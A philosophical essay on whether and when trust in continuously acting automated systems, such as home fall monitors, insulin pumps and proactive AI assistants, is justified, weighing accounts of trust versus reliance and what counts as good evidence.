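# When Trust Is Justified in an AI System That Continuously Monitors the World and Acts for People

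## What a continuous system does and why trusting it is a distinct problem

A continuous system is an automated system that repeatedly senses its surroundings, draws inferences, decides what to do and acts, without needing a request before each act. Examples include some insulin pumps, watches that phone the emergency services after a fall and, since autumn 2026, software assistants that look through a person's accounts for bills to cut and schedules to fix. People who use these systems leave decisions about their health, money and homes to machines they mostly don't watch. Whether they have good reason to do so is a question about trust, and philosophers, ethicists of technology and statisticians have each worked on parts of it.

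In 1999, Philips Research put forward a vision of homes full of networked devices that recognise the people in them and respond to their needs. *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) examines that vision. In one scenario from the literature on ambient intelligence, a camera recognises a young mother coming home and the house unlocks the front door. The refrigerator then works out what the family has run out of, collects prices from five supermarkets and sends an order to the cheapest. Brey used a distinction made by David Tennenhouse of Intel Research between interactive computing, in which a person enters a command and waits for the response, and proactive computing, in which the machine anticipates what the person needs and acts on it. Tennenhouse thought the change to proactive computing was unavoidable once hundreds of devices surround each person, because nobody can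 give instructions to all of them. Brey noted the paradox that control "is to be gained by giving it away", and was less sure that people always benefit from the exchange. A device can draw the wrong inference about a person or a situation and then act on it.

### The loop in one home

In an invented example of this loop, an older woman lives alone. Radar units in her bedroom, bathroom and living room detect where she is, whether she is moving and how she is breathing. A wristband measures her pulse, a contact sensor detects when the front door opens, and a dispenser counts her tablets. The home system reads these sensors and can call an ambulance, unlock the front door and reorder her medicine. It makes one decision a minute.

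Suppose that at 2:14 a.m. the bathroom radar detects a body at floor height, breathing and still, while the wristband detects a fast pulse. This is the sensing step. In the inference step, software uses these readings to estimate what is happening. She may have fallen, or she may be kneeling to look for something under the basin. In the decision step, the system uses that estimate to weigh the consequences of acting against those of waiting. It then acts or does nothing, and at 2:15 the loop starts again with new readings, which include the effects of anything it did a minute earlier, such as unlocking a door.

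Inference and decision are separate steps, and the same estimate can support different decisions. A one-in-three chance of a fall may be enough to justify calling an ambulance but far too low to justify unlocking the front door in the middle of the night. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on always-on assistants, gives the general rule that a system should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. Research on interruptions from 1999 to 2017 worked out the cost side of that rule with some rigour, but the machines of the time could do little once they had interrupted. According to An, recent AI agents can finish complicated tasks, but the choice of when to act unprompted remains unmodelled. How often a system with a given rule will raise false alarms or miss real events can be calculated, and it depends heavily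 on how often the system makes decisions.

A system that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day and 525,600 a year, and nearly all of them are decisions to do nothing. If the home system calls one ambulance in a year, unlocks the door once to let the crew in and reorders medicine twelve times, it has acted 14 times. The other 525,586 decisions have left nothing for the woman to see.

### Always-on systems in use in 2026

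Automated insulin delivery is probably the purest working example of a continuous system. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm predicts where the level is heading and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin accordingly (Omnipod, *What is an automated insulin delivery (AID) system?*). The Omnipod 5 pump does this every five minutes. It uses the current reading and a prediction for 60 minutes ahead to steer towards a target between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (Omnipod, *Automated Mode*). MiniMed, a competitor, advertises up to 288 adjustments a day for its 780G pump, a fifth of the home system's rate. Isaacs (2026) points out in *Building A Consensus Definition for Fully Closed-Loop Systems* that these pumps still depend on their users to announce meals and exercise.

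The Apple Watch monitors its wearer for hard falls and can call emergency services by itself. According to Apple, when the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert. If the wearer is moving, it waits for a response and does not call automatically. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown. Unless someone cancels, it then calls emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives the wearer's location. The feature turns on automatically for users who have entered an age of 55 or over. Apple warns that the watch "cannot detect all falls" and may mistake high-impact activity for a fall.

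Monitoring schemes in China are closer still to the invented home, although people do more of the work in them. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a Hefei district where over 600 older people living alone have door sensors and smoke detectors in their homes. A community worker receives an alert when a door has shown no activity for more than 24 hours. The scheme produces around a dozen alerts a day, and relatives, community workers or officials follow up each one. *AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces one alarm through a similar arrangement in Wuxi. At 1:10 one February morning, a radar monitor signalled that an older woman had left her bed. An operator saw that nobody was near the device, phoned her three times without an answer, and rang her family at 1:15. Relatives drove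 over, found that she had slipped in the living room, and reported back at 1:26. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29.

The radar in Wuxi had detected only that the woman was out of bed. In those 19 minutes, people inferred that something was wrong, checked, and decided what to do. The home system would do all of that itself, perhaps within a minute or two, and nobody would go to look first.

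The newest of these systems monitor data instead of bodies. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can work around the clock towards its user's goals, according to the Japanese launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists tasks such as scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and budgeting. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they would "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Purchases through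 OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Anthropic announced a rival, Claude Duet, in October, though Schoon (2026) noted in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* that it was not yet widely available.

The companies sell these systems on their ability to act unprompted. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, writing as an OpenAI executive, complained that most agents still need someone to tell them what to do. She said the real breakthrough would be assistants that understand a person's goals and don't wait for a prompt.

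### What changes when nobody asks

Someone who requests a result is prepared to check it. When the woman presses the button on a blood-pressure monitor, she knows that a reading is coming and roughly what it should look like, and if it seems odd she can take it again before anything follows from it. The home system gives her no such chance. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes the agency of AI assistants as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions towards a user's goal without anyone specifying each action in advance. In its example, organising a birthday party, the user at least asked for the party. Nobody asks the home system for an ambulance at 2:14 in the morning, so it also has to decide when to act.

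She could not approve every decision. At five seconds each, 1,440 approvals a day would take two hours, and she would have to wake every minute of the night to give them. Designers therefore require approval only for the most important actions. A dot, for example, waits for approval before it asks for a refund. The Apple Watch instead acts if the user hasn't responded when the countdown ends, which makes sense because the user may be unconscious.

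Both arrangements cover only the actions the system proposes, not its decisions to do nothing, and a fatal mistake could easily be one of those decisions. Suppose the woman really has fallen at 2:14, but the software classifies the shape on the bathroom floor as a heap of towels and sends no alert. To her daughter in another city, that night looks like the several hundred uneventful nights before it until her mother doesn't answer the phone. A false alarm, by contrast, comes to light within minutes because an ambulance crew arrives. Someone who judges the home system by what she has noticed will therefore have a fair idea of its false alarms but hardly any idea of what it has missed.

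This is why trusting a continuous system is a distinct problem. In the philosophical literature, trust matters most when one party cannot monitor the other, or chooses not to. Manzini and colleagues write that the more evidence people have that their expectations will be met, the less they need to trust. A person who uses a tool on request gathers a little of that evidence with every use, but the woman at home gathers very little however long she lives with the system, and she has given it powers that most tools lack.

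### Reliance, trust and the two ways trust can be right

To rely on something is to act in a way that counts on it working as expected. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose account is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person can rely on something happening while doubting that it will, because reliance only requires planning as if it will. The woman relies on the home system if she stops wearing her old alarm pendant, and her daughter relies on it if she gives up phoning every evening.

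To trust someone is to be willing to rely on them and to expect that they ought to do their part, not just that they probably will. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague is bad at judging quantities and always brings too much lunch, so you come to rely on the leftovers. If there are none one day, you go hungry but have no complaint, because the colleague never agreed to feed you. If the two of you had agreed to eat together, you could reasonably feel let down. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of "ought" can apply to a machine or only to the people and companies behind it.

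Trust is justified when the trusting person's evidence supports it. It is well placed when the thing trusted is in fact trustworthy, whatever the evidence; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "well-grounded" trust. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose the daughter has read an independent test of the home system and two years of records from several thousand homes, and both are good. Last night, however, the developer sent out a software update with a fault that stops the bathroom radar from detecting a person on the floor, and nobody has noticed yet. Her trust is justified by the evidence she read, but it is misplaced because of the fault. A neighbour, meanwhile, buys a home system because he likes its voice, and the product happens to be excellent. His trust is well placed but unjustified, since he would also have bought a useless system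 with the same voice.

People ultimately want their trust to be well placed, because a faulty radar will not call an ambulance even if they had good reason to trust it. Manzini and colleagues concede this but build their account on justified trust, because people can only work from the evidence they have. In their usage, trust is justified when a person has good reason to trust, whether or not refusing would be a mistake. That seems the right standard for the woman as well, since she may look at excellent evidence and still prefer her pendant.

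### Trust is for a task

The question "Do you trust the home system?" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the system is trusted to do. Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation, in which someone trusts someone or something to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. A minority hold that plain trust in a person, with no task in view, comes first. One of them, Paul Faulkner, points to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of what for. That may well be true of infants, but it is a poor model for a product whose owner can grant it powers one at a time.

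Each of the home system's powers depends on different things going right. Detecting a fall depends on the radar and on software that can tell a person from a heap of towels. Unlocking the door safely depends on correctly identifying who is outside. Reordering medicine requires an accurate tablet count and an up-to-date prescription. It also spends her money, so it matters which pharmacy gets the order, at what price, and whether the operator earns a commission. If the system correctly detected fifty falls in a row, she would have decent evidence about the radar and its software, but almost none about the pharmacy bill. She could sensibly let the system call an ambulance without asking but require it to check with her before buying anything, as dots do with refunds.

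## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine, even with their lives, but cannot trust it. On this view, trust is an attitude towards beings with motives, so extending it to an insulin pump or a radar unit is a category mistake. If they are right, the woman at home may have excellent reasons to rely on the home system, but any trust she has is properly trust in the people who built it or run it. Other philosophers have tried to explain how trust could apply to the machine itself. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "trust", but some of it affects what evidence she should ask for, and about whom.

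### The case for a category mistake

Annette Baier's 1986 work gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that people in Königsberg could plan around it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that philosophers have used the case ever since to show that one person can rely on another without trusting them. If Kant had skipped his walk one day, his neighbours might have been late for something, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, the difference is that trusting people means relying on their good will, and so accepting vulnerability to their ill will.

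In 1994, Richard Holton distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when it fails. People who trust someone hold that person responsible and are ready to feel "reactive attitudes" such as blame and resentment. They feel betrayed when a trusted friend lets them down, but only disappointed when a machine breaks down. Holton did not accept that good will explains the difference, because a confidence trickster relies on his victims' good will without trusting them.

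Karen Jones explicitly denied in 1996 that machines can be trusted. "One can only trust things that have wills", she wrote (quoted in Nickel 2011, *Trust in Technological Systems*). Her old car was reliable, but she did not think it could be trustworthy. In her account, someone who trusts expects the other person to be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on them. The home system has no good will towards the woman, it makes no sense to blame it, and her dependence on it gives it no motive to watch more carefully.

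Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turned these ideas into a checklist and applied it to AI. He was criticising a 2019 proposal by a European Commission expert group that people should be able to trust AI systems themselves as well as the organisations behind them. On Ryan's list, a person who trusts someone with a task is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, may feel betrayed if they fail, and believes they have a suitable motive. The motive is good will on what Ryan calls the affective account of trust, and a commitment to do what one ought to do on the normative account. The rational account treats trust as a prediction and leaves out both motive and betrayal.

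The woman can be confident in the home system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But it can't betray her and it has no motives, so it satisfies only the rational account. Ryan denies that the rational account describes trust at all. He borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour accurately, yet it seems wrong to say they trust him. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it.

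Potter's case is convincing about employers but is weaker evidence about machines, which have no bad motives to hide. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) argues more generally that applying a model of human trust to machines is a choice that needs justification, especially as philosophers have not agreed on what trust between people is.

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the philosopher Pepijn Al argues from the purpose of trust. People depend on one another, and telling a trustworthy person "I'm counting on you" gives them an extra reason to come through, so trust reduces some of the risk of depending on people. A driver's confidence doesn't stop a car from breaking down, and YouTube's recommendations don't improve because a viewer trusts them. Al allows for trust in dogs and hospitals because both can respond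 to it. He holds that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

This fits the home system well, since the bathroom radar works the same whether or not the woman trusts it. It fits assistants such as OpenAI's dots less well, because their behaviour depends on what the user types, and a user can type "I'm counting on you". If that changed how the assistant acted, it would hardly show that the assistant cared, but Al's contrast between people and machines rests on the claim that trusting a machine doesn't change how it acts.

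### Trusting the people behind the machine

Ryan and Al both allow that people can trust the companies that make and run AI systems. Some philosophers go further and say that "trusting a machine" is always shorthand for trusting people. In Gloria Origgi's example, someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble really trusts the people who built it and those who maintain it. According to Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Margit Sutrop has taken the same position on AI.

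Nickel objects with the example of starting his Honda. When he turns the key, he relies on the car, not Honda's employees, to fire the ignition. He adds the principle that you can trust something to perform in a certain way only if you, or somebody you care about, could rely on it to perform that way. Since he doesn't rely on Honda's employees to fire the ignition, he can't be trusting them to do it, so he must be trusting the car.

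In the home system's case, the objection refutes the claim that trust in a machine is only trust in people. At 2:14 a.m. no employee of the operator decides whether the shape on the bathroom floor is a woman or a heap of towels, so she can't be relying on an employee for that judgment. But the objection doesn't establish that she trusts the software. Nickel's last step assumes that the driver trusts something to fire the ignition. Ryan could reply that the driver merely relies on the car for that, and trusts Honda to do other things, such as design the car carefully and issue an honest recall if a part is faulty.

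Those other things are substantial in a continuous system. The woman depends on the operator's staff to replace a dead sensor, to test each software update before it goes out and to tell her if the radar has stopped working. These are human actions, and she can trust people to perform them. But Durán and Pozzi point out that when a system learns and adapts, its developers can't always foresee what it will do, so the company's good faith doesn't guarantee that the system will make a good decision in the bathroom.

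The accountability view, which De Fine Licht and Brülde (2021) set out in *On Defining “Reliance” and “Trust”*, is one answer to what it would take to trust the operator rather than merely predict its behaviour. In their broad sense of reliance, to rely on something for an outcome is to judge that it makes the outcome more probable, so a climber can rely on a rope. Relying on a person or an organisation also requires believing that they have the competence, motivation and opportunity to bring the outcome about. Trust requires a particular kind of motivation. The trusting person relies on the other party because they judge that it believes itself morally obliged to do the task, or responsible for caring about it.

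On this view, a passenger can trust a taxi driver who dislikes them, as long as they think the driver feels responsible for getting them to the right place. If they think the driver ought to feel responsible but doesn't, they may well blame him for taking them to the wrong place, but they never trusted him. This seems to describe everyday trust in professionals better than Baier's good will does, and it explains why people respond to broken trust with blame.

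On this view, the woman can only rely on the home system, because it has no beliefs about its moral obligations. Its operator can have such beliefs, at least in the sense that organisations believe anything, and she can look for signs of them. A contract that disclaims all responsibility for missed falls is some evidence that the operator doesn't regard her safety as its job, however well the radar works. This evidence isn't conclusive, because lawyers write contracts and the people on the night desk may see things differently.

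### Expecting a machine to do what it is supposed to do

Another way to answer Jones is to attribute some agency to machines. Durán and Pozzi describe how Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI systems to the Berlin key, which its owner can't take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to make people lock up, they count it as an agent in a weak sense, and they think AI systems are too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that an agent in this weak sense can be responsible for anything. Their doubt seems right, since we wouldn't hold the key responsible for a burglary.

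Nickel's own proposal, the entitlement account, keeps the idea that a trusted thing ought to perform but does not require it to be an agent. A person who trusts a device is willing to rely on it for something they value, and is committed to the view that relying on it is worthwhile and that they are entitled to its performance. This entitlement comes mainly from the device's function. A car is supposed to start because people design, advertise and buy cars to do that.

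Nickel's evidence is the way people react to breakdowns. Someone who judged only that their car would probably start has allowed for the chance that it won't, so if it doesn't, they should feel puzzled, lower their estimate and catch a bus. Many people get angry at the car instead. Nickel thinks this makes sense only if they also expected the car to start in a stronger sense, believing that it ought to. He adds that a gambler who has bet on heads has no grounds for anger at a coin that comes down tails, but that frustration with a coin is reasonable when a vending machine fails to recognise it, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines.

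This "ought" is weaker than a moral one. When Nickel saves a manuscript, he thinks he is entitled to find the latest version on the drive the next morning. If it isn't there, he may be angry at the program, but it doesn't follow that anybody has wronged him.

Anger alone proves little, because people also swear at doors they have walked into, even though a door's function is not to keep out of the way. Nickel partly concedes this, since he aims to show that the attitude exists and is intelligible but does not claim that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. The coins are better evidence because they show that some of these reactions are appropriate and others are not, depending on what the object is for.

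If the radar missed a fall, the daughter would lower her estimate of its accuracy, but she would also say that it was supposed to detect her mother's fall. She would be right, because the developer built and sold it to do that. If trusting something means being willing to rely on it and expecting that it ought to perform, the home system is something she can trust. It ought to detect falls in the sense that a clock ought to keep time. The operator has a moral obligation to repair it, and only the operator can be blamed.

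On Nickel's later account, published in 2022, people trust a system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose. The expectation is about the system, but any blame goes to its designers. This division suits a system that decides by itself when to call an ambulance, but Durán and Pozzi think it leaves unclear where the trust lies. Viehoff anticipates the reply that if the designers are the ones who can betray the user, they must also be the ones the user trusted.

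### Where a machine's obligations might come from

An entitlement based on function requires some way to tell what a machine's function is. Simion and Kelp (2023) offer one in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts can have obligations without a psychology because they acquire them from their functions. An artefact can have a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. For example, knives exist today partly because earlier knives benefited their users by cutting things, so a knife's function is to cut, regardless of what its maker intended.

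The distinction solves a problem with judging trustworthiness by design alone. A cancer-detection program that can't recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left them out of the plan works exactly as designed, but it is plainly less trustworthy than a program that finds them. Simion and Kelp can explain the difference by the program's etiological function. Programs of this kind stay in use because they find tumours, and this function takes precedence over the design function when the two conflict. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a fall detector that ignores bathrooms by leaving bathrooms out of the specification.

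Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that machines can have obligations of this sort but doubts that the account works far beyond cancer detection. A cancer detector has what he calls a representational function, which is to classify its inputs accurately. Most AI systems have practical functions instead. YouTube's recommender stays in use because it keeps people watching and so brings in advertising revenue, and research has implicated it in spreading conspiracy videos. If practical functions count, a recommender that is perfect at keeping people watching is maximally trustworthy, a conclusion Carter rejects outright. If only representational functions count, the account classes too many systems as untrustworthy. These include the recommender but also most other AI systems, even AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that writes code and doesn't seem to belong in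 the same class as the recommender.

The home system has functions of both kinds. Detecting a fall is representational, while reordering medicine is practical and could go wrong in much the way YouTube's recommender does. Suppose the operator keeps the reordering feature mainly because a pharmacy pays it a commission. Ordering more tablets than the woman needed would then fulfil the function that explains the feature's survival. Simion and Kelp could reply that their knife acquired its function by benefiting the people who used it, and require the same of software, so that a benefit to the company alone would not count. But the software's function would then depend much more on the user's interests than on the product's history.

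### Trust as not checking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines trust without the "ought." As Viehoff reports, Nguyen takes trust to be reliance with an unquestioning attitude. The trusting person is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will perform and to deflect questions about whether it will. A climber can have this attitude toward a rope, and nearly everyone has it toward the ground. Nguyen thinks the attitude matters because people who checked everything they depend on would get very little done. He also holds that people who stop questioning a tool make it part of their own ability to act.

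Nguyen's account gives odd results in some human cases. Kant's neighbours would trust him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, even though he had promised them nothing. People also sometimes seem to trust someone they still monitor. Viehoff suggests on behalf of accounts like Nguyen's that trust may require only the surprise in betrayal, when something a person had taken for granted is suddenly reversed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels this surprise, which is more than disappointment.

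The unquestioning attitude probably best describes living with a continuous system. The woman has to put nearly all of the 1,440 daily decisions out of her mind. But she can take the same attitude to a broken radar as to a working one, so the account needs a separate explanation of when the attitude is justified.

Ferrario connects not checking to something researchers can measure. He treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Other things being equal, people trust a system more when they use fewer resources to monitor it or expect to gain more from it. In his example, Bob, a lung specialist, and his colleagues use an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. They all rely on it appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob trusts it less, because he also studies its documentation, interrupts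 colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. Ferrario thinks people should want their reliance to be appropriate in this sense, efficient, and based on what the system can actually do.

Durán and Pozzi questioned why, in an earlier theory by Ferrario and colleagues, giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust, since people often rely on things they never check. The new version avoids this question by making trust a matter of degree. It also implies that anyone who relies on anything trusts it at least a little, so the employees in Potter's example trust their employer after all.

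Monitoring is also a doubtful measure when people have no real chance to do it. The woman doesn't check the home system while she is asleep, whether she has studied its record or simply has no alternative. Ferrario's measure includes her confidence, which may help to separate the two cases, but an observer can't infer her confidence from her behaviour. Nickel discusses a similar mistake in a study of electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates, which took the absence of requests for a recount as a sign of trust. He replies that people who can hardly avoid a system may only be putting up with it.

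### Whether the choice of word matters

Viehoff proposes treating the dispute as a question of design and asking which concept of trust would be best to have. He compares concepts that apply only to agents with concepts that also cover machines. He suggests that a good concept should separate trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, fit the feelings that follow a breach of trust, and make sense of distrust. He finds neither kind of concept clearly better, as long as people know which one they are using.

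Ryan and Al fear that a user who hears a product called trustworthy may think it cares about her, and that after a failure the company may find it easier to let the blame fall on the software. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is so common. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people willing to judge AI by its trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. He also thinks critics have overlooked a drawback of their own view. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either, and people can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff wants people to be able to express distrust when large companies more or less force a technology on them, though he admits that the effects of changing a concept are hard to predict.

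Suppose the woman's landlord installs the home system in every flat and she can't opt out. She can still wear her pendant, test the bathroom sensor each week and ask her daughter to keep phoning. We could naturally call this distrust of the system, but Ryan could say that she thinks the radar is unreliable and distrusts the landlord. She would do the same things under either description. Viehoff's argument therefore gives a reason to keep the wider concept but doesn't show that people need it.

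Durán and Pozzi conclude that researchers should deal thoroughly with reliability before asking whether morally loaded trust in AI is possible. But researchers disagree about how to establish reliability, including whether it requires looking inside the system.

### What each view would require of the home system

Reliability has to come first for the woman too, because nobody in this dispute thinks she should depend on a system that can't detect falls. People disagree about what else she needs to know.

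| View | What she can trust | Evidence she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance only (Ryan, Al) | The companies, never the system | How well the system performs; for trust, whether the companies respond to people who depend on them |
| Accountability (de Fine Licht and Brülde) | The operator, never the system | How well the system performs; for trust, whether the operator regards her safety as its responsibility |
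| Entitlement (Nickel) | The system | How well it performs, and what it is supposed to do |
| Functions (Simion and Kelp) | The system | How well it performs each task for which such systems stay in use |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The system | None in order to trust; how well it performs, if the trust is to be justified |
| Degree of reliance (Ferrario) | The system, to some degree | How well it performs, and how much checking she can safely give up |

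The choice of view makes almost no difference to a decision such as whether to let the system call an ambulance tonight. She needs to know how many falls it catches and how many false alarms it raises, whether she calls the result trust or reliance.

The choice matters more when only the company changes. Suppose a larger firm buys the operator, leaves the sensors and software alone, and tells its staff to treat home monitoring mainly as a way to sell medicine. The radar still detects falls as well as it did, so it is as worthy of trust as before if judged by performance and function, as Simion and Kelp or Ferrario would judge it. On the accountability view, she has lost her reason to trust the operator, although she can still rely on the radar tonight. She would be wise to take the change seriously whichever definition she prefers, because the new owner will decide what goes into the next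 software update.

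## What counts as a good reason to trust

The woman at home can learn about the home system and its operator from the brochure, a neighbour who owns one, an independent test, and her own months of living with it. Some of this information gives her good reason to trust the system, and some only reassures her. Telling the two apart requires an account of what a good reason is, and an answer to people who doubt that her reasons matter as long as the system works.

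### Whether reasons matter if the system works

Nickel argues that people are better off when they have adequate reasons for trusting the technology they use, a view he calls the justified trust ethic. The reasons have to support both parts of trust as he defines it, so the woman needs reason to believe both that the home system is likely enough to detect a fall and that it is supposed to detect one. How likely detection has to be depends on her aims and on how much risk she will accept. Nickel requires her to grasp the reasons, but not to be able to set them out or defend them. He also accepts that gathering reasons takes time and attention, which she may need more for other things.

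The rival view, which Nickel calls the trustworthiness ethic, is that designers should make the product as reliable and safe as they can, and then persuade people of this by whatever psychological means work. Nickel thinks that writers on trust and technology often take this view for granted. Loose vocabulary may make that easier. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for a property of the system and others use it for people's perception of the system. A soothing voice can improve that perception without making the system any more reliable.

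One argument for the trustworthiness ethic is that people reason badly about risk. Psychologists have found that people value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount, and that the way a risk is described changes how they judge it. The woman might therefore pay more for an upgrade that cut missed falls from one in a hundred to none than for one that cut them from five in a hundred to three, although the second would prevent twice as many. If she can't use the figures properly, it is hard to see how they could justify her trust. Perhaps people trust in order to avoid this kind of reasoning.

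Nickel replies that users can understand some good evidence without doing arithmetic. A user can understand that the designer faces a penalty if the product fails, or that independent parties who share her values have staked their reputations on it. In both cases she learns that the designer has a strong interest in serving her.

Penalties for failure seem to give some reason to trust a system, but they are better evidence of a company's motive than of its ability. A company that would face a ruinous fine for every fall its radar missed has a strong reason to build a good one, but may not know how. An independent party's reputation is evidence about the radar only if that party has tested it. So someone has to work out how reliable the radar is, even if the user doesn't.

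The other argument comes from Plato's *Meno*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains, Socrates observes that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Similarly, if the home system works, the ambulance will arrive just as quickly for a woman who trusted the system because of its brochure as for one who studied the test results.

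Plato held that knowledge is "tied down" to the truth in a way that mere true belief is not. Nickel applies this idea to trust, arguing that trust without sound reasons is easily lost. In his example, he joins a social network and trusts it with his private details only because his friends have had no trouble. Then a friend tells him that a design flaw exposed her details, when in fact she made a mistake herself. His trust may vanish, even though the site is safe. If he also knew that an independent body checks the site's privacy standards, he might hesitate to leave. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has defended the related claim that knowledge is more stable than true belief, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge*.

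Unfounded trust can be stubborn as well as brittle, so brittleness is probably not the whole problem. In both cases, the trust responds to the wrong things. The neighbour who chose his home system for its voice may go on trusting it after it fails to detect two falls, because the voice is still pleasant.

*The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge* (Dutant, 2012) also suggests a more direct answer to the Meno argument. Dutant denies that knowledge is better than mere true belief, and thinks people who disagree are confusing value with expected value. Expected value is what counts for the woman, because she has to choose before she knows which systems work. Suppose 60% of the systems on sale work properly and their voices are no guide to which. If she chooses by voice, she has a 60% chance of getting one that works. Now suppose there is a test that 95% of working systems and 10% of faulty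 ones pass. If she picks at random from the systems that pass, her chance rises to about 93%. A working system chosen by voice would keep her just as safe as one chosen by the test, but the test makes her more likely to get one.

Nickel's remaining reply is that respecting people means letting them give considered consent to important decisions that affect them, using relevant information. Doctors normally apply this principle to the risks and benefits of a treatment. Nickel extends it to a person's reasons for trust, and to any technology that has significant effects and that she is free to choose. He concedes that users have limited ability to calculate risks, but thinks designers should fit the information to that ability instead of bypassing it. He concludes that the makers of a trustworthy product must provide sound evidence for trusting it, and no misleading evidence. This is probably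 his best reply to a developer who has a good product and could make persuaded trust perfectly stable. Such a developer might do the woman no harm, but would still be managing her trust without giving her the information to decide for herself.

### When the doctor no longer stands in between

*Sound Trust and the Ethics of Telecare* (Voerman and Nickel, 2016) describes what happens when a patient no longer has someone to judge medical technology for her. In the paper, telecare covers web-based services through which patients monitor their health at home, answer questionnaires and receive coaching, some of it automated. The argument draws on interviews with patients, clinicians, developers and insurers.

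In a clinic, a patient trusts her doctor and counts on the doctor to notice if the laboratory, the equipment or the pills aren't working, so she doesn't decide separately whether to rely on each of them. Voerman and Nickel call this the doctor's gatekeeper role. In telecare, a third party maintains the service, software designers and remote support staff take on some of the responsibility, and the patient herself does jobs that clinical staff used to do, such as daily measurements. Her doctor can't fully understand or supervise her dealings with the software, so she has to form her own expectations of a system she has never had to judge, and she may not know what is reasonable to expect. Hospitals and insurers, who may want to cut costs, can also reach her more directly.

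Voerman and Nickel infer that many ethical worries about telecare are really worries about missing reasons for trust. They see nothing inherently wrong with a remote company or software providing care, so long as it works well, treats patients fairly and gives them reason to be confident of this. They make exceptions for surveillance, careless handling of data and interruptions in care. A patient's trust doesn't make these acceptable, and she couldn't soundly trust a service that does them.

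The obvious remedy, putting the doctor back, would overburden the doctor. A doctor with ten patients on the home system would have 14,400 decisions a day to supervise. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Buhr, Onder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in its use cases. The more autonomous and opaque an AI system is, the more its users need trust in the doctor to bridge gaps in reliability, which threatens to overburden the doctor.

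### Basing and backing

Voerman and Nickel therefore ask what reasons the patient could have herself. They call trust sound when good reasons support the expectations it contains. A patient who trusts a service to notify her when she needs to act expects both that it will do so and that it is supposed to. The first expectation is supported if the notifications have always come, and the second if the manual describes the feature.

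Her reasons have to meet two requirements. One, the basing requirement, is that she must hold the expectation because of those reasons. Voerman and Nickel imagine a patient who expects notifications but has never read the home page that promises them. The promise can't justify the patient's expectation, because it played no part in forming it. Likewise, an excellent test report doesn't justify the woman's trust in the home system if she has never read it.

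The backing requirement is that a patient's reason for trust must be good, meaning that it reliably goes together with the performance she expects. She fails it if she misunderstood the home page, or if the home page makes an unsupported claim. She fails even if her expectation turns out to be accurate, because she could as easily have been wrong.

The woman's most natural reason for trusting the home system also fails the backing requirement. She feels safe because she has had it for a year and nothing bad has happened. But if she hasn't fallen, the year would have been just as uneventful with a dead radar as with a working one. She and her daughter would learn more in two minutes if the daughter lay down on the bathroom floor and waited for the alarm, since a dead radar would fail that test. The test would still cover only one staged fall by a younger woman.

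Both requirements can be met without certainty. Good records from thousands of homes support the daughter's trust even if last night's update was faulty, because systems with such records usually perform well.

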